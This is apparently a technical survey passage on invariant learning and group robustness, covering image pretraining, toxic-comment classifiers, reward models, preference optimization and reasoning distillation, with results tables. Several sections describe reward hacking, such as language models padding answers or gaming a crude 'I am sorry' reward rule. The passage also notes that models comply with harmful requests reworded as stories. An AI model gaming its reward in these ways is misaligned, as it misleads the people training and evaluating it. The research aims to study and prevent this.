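The models that remained fair in new settings were often those whose features contained the least demographic information. This finding gives some support to methods that remove information about a group or environment. But the models may also differ in other ways, so it does not prove that removing the information made them fairer.

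### Large pretrained models

Almost all the image models in these benchmarks start from a network that has already learned from another dataset. The published DomainBed paper suggests that, among networks pretrained on ImageNet, accuracy in new environments depends mainly on how accurate the network was on ImageNet. Yang and colleagues varied the pretraining data directly in 2023. The table shows worst-group accuracy in percent for one architecture, a vision transformer, after further training by ERM. They chose the models by worst-class accuracy, without group labels:

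| Pretraining data | Number of images | CheXpert | NICO++ | Waterbirds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-1K, with labels | 1.2 million | 40.4 | 33.3 | 49.4 |
| ImageNet-21K, with labels | 14 million | 47.5 | 50.0 | 69.9 |
| Instagram, with hashtags | 3.6 billion | 52.5 | 50.0 | 82.7 |
| OpenAI's CLIP data, with captions | 400 million | 42.2 | 33.3 | 26.5 |
| LAION-2B, with captions | 2.3 billion | 49.2 | 30.0 | 45.2 |

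On Waterbirds, pretraining on the Instagram pictures instead of the smallest labelled dataset raised accuracy by about 33 points, without any group labels or invariance penalty. Yang and colleagues conclude that larger and more varied pretraining data give better results, but size alone is not enough. Both models pretrained on captions did worse on Waterbirds than the one pretrained on only 1.2 million labelled images. On X-rays, the Instagram pictures added only about 12 points.

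These gains are hard to interpret as domain generalization, which requires test environments that are absent from training. A benchmark can withhold all its sketches during the final stage of training, but the billions of web pictures used for pretraining probably included many sketches. The model's accuracy on sketches may therefore come from earlier exposure to the style rather than an ability to extrapolate to a new one. The smaller gain on X-rays would fit this explanation, since X-rays are rare on Instagram, but Yang and colleagues did not measure the overlap between the pretraining data and the test environments.

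*Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* recommends starting from self-supervised networks, which learn from images without labels, to measure generalization more accurately. These networks cannot learn the test classes from pretraining labels, but their pretraining images may still overlap with the test images, so a fair test would also need environments unlike anything in the pretraining data.

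### A 2026 challenger on DomainBed

Researchers continue to claim progress on DomainBed with new methods. *Geometric Rate–Distortion Invariance for Domain Generalization*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), proposes a method called RDI, which represents each class in each environment as a low-dimensional plane in feature space. Training aligns the planes for each class more closely across environments, so that the features of dog photographs and dog sketches, for example, vary in similar directions. A second term in the training objective controls how much space the features fill and keeps them from collapsing, which would erase the differences between classes.

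RDI belongs with conditional matching, which compares features within each class, rather than with IRM's invariant prediction. The paper's stability guarantees for finite samples hold only if the shift between environments is bounded.

In an August 2026 news report, *新算法实现AI精准跨域判别*, Gan Xiao (甘晓, 2026) wrote that RDI's average accuracy on DomainBed was significantly higher than that of mainstream invariance methods, with both convolutional networks and transformers. The RDI paper's abstract describes the method only as "competitive with strong DG baselines" (DG is domain generalization). Both statements can be true, because the mainstream invariance methods are not necessarily the strong baselines. In the 2021 results, a method could beat IRM by a point on average and still be slightly behind ERM.

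## Invariance and group robustness in text classifiers, reward models and language models

With text, an environment can be a forum, a subject area or a way of wording a request. A group can be the harmless comments that mention a religion, or the annotators from one country. Some attributes can define either. For example, WILDS used the identities mentioned in online comments to define groups, but the same identities can also define environments.

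### Toxic comments

Adragna, Creager and colleagues (2020), in *Fairness and Robustness in Invariant Learning*, applied IRM to detecting toxic comments on news sites. About 28% of the comments about Black people were labeled toxic, compared with about 11% of all comments, so a classifier can learn to treat mentions of an identity as a sign of toxicity.

The design copies Colored MNIST, with mention of an identity in place of color. In each environment, half of the comments are toxic and half mention the identity. In one training environment, 80% of the comments are either toxic and mention the identity or non-toxic and don't mention it. This share is 90% in the other training environment and 10% in the test environment. Adragna and colleagues repeated the experiment for four identities, using logistic regression on numerical summaries of the comments.

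They measured fairness partly by the equalized odds gap. This compares comments that mention the identity with those that don't, and averages the differences in two error rates: harmless comments classified as toxic, and toxic comments classified as harmless. All figures are in percent:

| Identity | Training accuracy, ERM | Training accuracy, IRM | Test accuracy, ERM | Test accuracy, IRM | Test gap, ERM | Test gap, IRM |
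|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 85.3 | 80.6 | 48.2 | 58.1 | 49.6 | 29.8 |
| Muslim | 84.7 | 81.1 | 48.6 | 57.0 | 48.8 | 32.5 |
| LGBTQ | 84.4 | 78.7 | 55.7 | 60.5 | 38.2 | 23.6 |
| Neurodiverse | 83.0 | 80.3 | 63.0 | 62.5 | 26.9 | 25.0 |

Training accuracy is for held-out comments from the training environments. IRM improved test accuracy by 5 to 10 points for three of the four identities and narrowed the gap for all four. Test accuracy remained far below the 80% that Adragna and colleagues estimate for a fully invariant model.

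Their other fairness measure, demographic parity, compares the share of comments classified as toxic among those that mention an identity with the share among those that don't. IRM reduced this difference from 10.3 to 2.4 points for the Black identity. But the measure is misleading here because a perfect classifier would have a difference of 80 points. In the test environment, 10% of the comments that mention the identity are toxic, compared with 90% of the others.

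Adragna and colleagues added the identity label to the inputs to check whether IRM relied less on identity than ERM did. ERM's test accuracy fell by 8 to 16 points and IRM's by about 2 to 6, which supports their explanation.

They suspect that IRM relied on comment length instead. When they represented each comment by the sum of its word vectors, which tends to be larger for longer comments, IRM reached 62.3% in the test environment. With the average of the same vectors, which removes most information about length, it scored 50%, no better than guessing. Length doesn't cause toxicity, and it would be a poor guide on a platform that limits post length.

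Too strong a penalty could also explain the drop to 50%, because it produces a model that guesses. Adragna and colleagues chose settings by accuracy in the training and test environments combined. By that measure, a model that guesses (50% in both) ranks above one like ERM's, which scored 85% in training and 12% in the test with averaged vectors.

As in Colored MNIST, the test environment differed from the training environments only in the proportions of four known groups, so group DRO with the same identity labels would also cover it. Adragna and colleagues suggest that subforums of a site such as Reddit could serve as natural environments, which would be a harder test.

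### How a reward model learns the wrong cue

A reward model scores a language model's answers. Its training data consist of pairs of answers to the same prompt, with a record of which one a person preferred. For a prompt x, a preferred answer y₁ and a rejected answer y₂, the usual loss is

−log σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)),

where r is the score and σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ) turns the difference into a probability. If the preferred answer scores 2 points higher, the model gives it an 88% chance of being preferred. Developers then train a language model to write answers with high scores, a procedure called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

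Suppose people prefer the longer answer in 70% of pairs because longer answers tend to contain more useful detail. A reward model that measures only length is then right 70% of the time on new pairs from the same source. But a language model can raise its reward by padding its answers, which breaks the link between length and usefulness. RLHF can therefore create an environment in which the cue fails. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, give length and sycophancy (flattering or agreeing with the user) as typical cues of this kind.

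### Equal returns across inferred groups

Zheng, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Generalization of Alignment with Human Preferences through Group Invariant Learning*, apply an invariance penalty to the language model rather than to the reward model. Their objective is to maximize

average return − β Var(R₁, R₂),

where the return is the total reward for an answer, R₁ and R₂ are the average returns of two groups, and β sets the weight of the penalty. There are no group labels. A classifier sorts the answers into two groups so as to make the variance as large as possible, much as EIIL infers environments, and the language model learns to make it small. The two take turns during training. The method also lets the language model move further from its starting point on the harder group.

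Zheng and colleagues tested the new method on Llama 2 7B. Human judges compared its answers with those of standard RLHF, which penalizes all departures from the starting model equally. On prompts about harmful subjects, the new method won 38.7% of comparisons, lost 25.8% and tied the rest. It won 28.5% and lost 10.8% on requests for help, and won 37.1% and lost 20.2% on summaries. With GPT-4 as the judge, removing the group penalty reduced wins on harmful subjects from 40.4% to 31.1%, so the penalty accounts for much of the gain.

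They also tested the method on unseen sources, using harmful prompts from another dataset and news articles instead of Reddit posts, and it still did better than the alternatives. This is evidence of extrapolation, although the inferred groups separate easy cases from hard ones and need not correspond to sources.

If the reward model overvalues length, the language model can earn equal returns in both groups by writing long answers, so equal returns do not imply invariant prediction. The variance penalty can also favor worse answers. Suppose two groups of equal size have returns of 8 and 4, and β is 1. The average is 6 and the variance is 4, so the objective is 2. Lowering the better group's return to 6 reduces the average to 5 and the variance to 1, which raises the objective to 4 without helping the other group.

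### The worst loss among known groups

Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, start from groups of annotators whose preferences differ. They build on direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the language model on the preference pairs without a separate reward model. DPO replaces the difference in scores with βh, where

h = log[π(y₁|x)/π₀(y₁|x)] − log[π(y₂|x)/π₀(y₂|x)].

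Here π is the model's probability of writing an answer, π₀ is the same probability before this training, and β is a scaling constant. The loss is small when training has made the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one. With L_g for the average loss on group g, the group robust objective is to

minimize max_g L_g(π) over π.

This is group DRO applied to preferences. The algorithm is similar and, as Ramesh and colleagues note, it gives the same protection against mixtures of the known groups. Unlike in the image experiments, the prompt names the group, so the model can answer differently for each.

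Their main experiment used survey questions answered by people in Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan. For each country, the preferred answer was the most popular option, and the rejected answer was another option chosen at random. They fine-tuned Gemma-2B, a small open model, with a version of the method that uses a squared loss. This gave a lower loss and higher accuracy on the worst group than the same training without group weights, and the groups' losses were closer together. The two weakest groups were already behind before preference training, and the algorithm gave them more weight.

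The test used the same five countries, so it doesn't show how the method would perform on a sixth. Choosing the most popular option also hides disagreement within a country, so a model can satisfy the objective while ignoring 40% of a country's respondents on every question. Ramesh and colleagues acknowledge that the method offers little advantage when groups are balanced and equally difficult.

*In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (Sun, Xu and Wei, 2026) presents a reward model that infers what an unseen group values from a few of that group's preferences, without retraining. Strictly, this is adaptation rather than domain generalization, because the model needs some data from the new group.

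### One request, several wordings

A language model may refuse a harmful request when it is worded plainly but comply when the same request is part of a story. In *Towards Context-Invariant Safety Alignment for Large Language Models*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026) therefore treat different wordings of the same request as environments. Some are multiple-choice or true-or-false versions, whose answers a program can check. Others are open-ended, so another language model has to judge the answers, which is less reliable.

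The variance penalty from risk extrapolation works badly here, for the reason the example with returns of 8 and 4 suggests. A model usually does better on the checkable versions, and one way to close the gap is to do worse on them. Wang and colleagues instead use the checkable versions as an anchor. With R_c for the risk on an open-ended version and R_a for the risk on the anchor, their penalty is

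Σ_c (R_c − R_a)²,

where training treats R_a as a constant. The penalty then gives the model no direct incentive to get worse on the anchor, although the weights are shared and changes made for one version can still affect another.

They trained Qwen-2.5-14B with group relative policy optimization, a reinforcement learning method that compares several answers to the same prompt. (It shares the abbreviation GRPO with the method by Ramesh and colleagues but is unrelated.) The table shows the percentage of tasks on which the model got every version right:

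| Training | Safety, familiar prompts | Safety, new prompts | Moral choices, new prompts | Math, new prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No invariance penalty | 71.2 | 13.7 | 14.7 | 40.7 |
| Variance penalty | 35.4 | 8.8 | 3.7 | 42.5 |
| Anchored penalty | 84.6 | 60.8 | 47.8 | 61.1 |

All three models were trained on the same prompts, so the differences come from the objective. The variance penalty did little harm in math, where a program can check most versions and the anchor has less of an advantage in reliability.

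The new prompts came from different generating models and procedures, so the test covers unseen wordings, though within the same three kinds of task. In a further test, Wang and colleagues replaced the judge for open-ended safety prompts with a crude rule that rewarded phrases such as "I am sorry". The ordinarily trained model earned nearly perfect rewards but scored poorly with a stricter judge. The anchored model also learned to satisfy the rule but scored much better with the stricter judge.

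### Reward models that filter out cues

Several earlier methods remove a known cue from the reward model, for example by giving length and quality separate scores. Yang and colleagues object that developers can't anticipate every cue. Their method, CausalRM, splits the network's features into a "causal" part, which alone determines the reward, and a "non-causal" part. An adversary is trained to predict people's preferences from the non-causal part, while gradient reversal, the technique from domain-adversarial training, trains the features to prevent this. Another loss term requires the two parts together to preserve the original features.

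The preference data come from a single pool without environment labels, so by the impossibility result of Lin and colleagues, they do not determine which features are invariant. The adversary may even be counterproductive. If length predicts preferences in the training data, removing everything predictive from the non-causal part pushes length into the causal part. Limiting the information in the causal part counteracts this, but the limit doesn't distinguish length from quality.

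Yang and colleagues nevertheless report that CausalRM was less sensitive to length and sycophancy and improved the language models trained with it. Their tests included unseen datasets, such as five collections of math problems and four sets of dialogue or question-answering data. The results suggest that the method's built-in assumptions suited these data but don't guarantee that it will work for other cues.

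*Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) also limits the information that reaches the reward. It reports that answers which exploit the reward model appear as outliers among the compressed features, and it penalizes the language model for producing such answers. Developers can use these outliers as a warning sign during training without having to name the cue.

### Spurious cues in supervised and preference fine-tuning

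In a Scale AI study, *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models*, Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues (2025) found that such cues affect ordinary fine-tuning unevenly. They planted cues in 10% or 90% of the training data for questions about documents, math problems and writing instructions. In one case, correct answers contained an irrelevant date and incorrect ones did not. In another, the correct answers to math problems all lay between 1 and 5.

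They compared supervised fine-tuning, which imitates the correct answers, with two preference methods, DPO and Kahneman–Tversky optimization (KTO). They trained 162 models, one for each combination of three Llama models, nine datasets, three methods and two levels of contamination. More contamination often lowered accuracy, but in some math settings accuracy stayed level or rose. Supervised fine-tuning did better on most document questions, while the preference methods did better in math. On some document tasks, supervised fine-tuning had an accuracy of about 40% to 48%, compared with 30% to 34% for the preference methods.

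The tests required extrapolation because they used wider distributions than the training data, such as math problems with answers above 5. But none of the methods aimed at invariance or worst-group accuracy. The two levels of contamination could have served as two environments for IRM, since the link between cue and correctness differs between them, but Shuieh and colleagues trained on each level separately.

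### Invariant gradients for reasoning

*Invariant Gradient Alignment for Robust Reasoning Distillation* (Cheng, Dai and Sun, 2026) uses subject areas as environments. In distillation, a small "student" model learns from solutions written by a larger "teacher". The teacher, GPT-4.5, rewrote each problem as four problems with the same logical structure, in mathematics, medicine, law and science. After filtering, 39,000 sets of four remained.

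The method adds no penalty to the loss. It computes the gradient separately for each subject and shrinks the update of any weight on which the subjects disagree. If ḡ is the average gradient for a weight and V its variance across subjects, the update uses

ḡ × exp(−τV), with τ = 0.5.

Gradients of 1, 1, 1 and 1 have a variance of 0, so the update keeps its full size. Gradients of 3, 1, −1 and 1 also average 1, but their variance is 2, and the update shrinks to 37% of its full size. The effect depends on the scale of the gradients. Individual gradients in large networks are often far below 1, and at a variance of 0.0001 the update keeps 99.995% of its size.

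Cheng and colleagues report these accuracies, in percent, for a Llama 2 student with 7 billion parameters on test sets they describe as out of distribution:

| Method | ARB (graduate-level problems) | LogiQA 2.0 (logic) | ReClor (logical reading) | MATH (competition problems) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 65.1 | 61.2 | 70.3 | 58.4 |
| IRM | 69.1 | 64.3 | 72.7 | 60.8 |
| Variance of risks | 69.8 | 64.9 | 73.1 | 61.3 |
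| Best earlier gradient method | 73.2 | 69.3 | 76.5 | 65.8 |
| Invariant Gradient Alignment | 79.4 | 74.8 | 82.1 | 71.6 |

IRM's lead of 2 to 4 points over ERM is larger than in most of the image benchmarks, but the ERM baseline is doubtful. When Cheng and colleagues switched off the shrinking and averaged the four gradients, the student reached 75.1% on ARB. As they describe it, ERM used the same problems and should also follow the average gradient, yet it scored 10 points lower. On these figures, the shrinking accounts for only about 4 of the 14 points gained over ERM on ARB. In several of their component tests, scores on three different benchmarks also changed by the same amount, to a tenth of a point, which would be unusual in independent measurements.

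The test environments were only partly new. For ARB, Cheng and colleagues withheld the benchmark's law and biology problems from training, but the rewritten problems already covered inference in law and biology. The MATH test included geometry, which the mathematics environment also covered. The sources were more clearly new for LogiQA, where the training texts came from business and academia and the test texts came from news and government reports. The ReClor test used the benchmark's harder questions, which differ in difficulty rather than in source.
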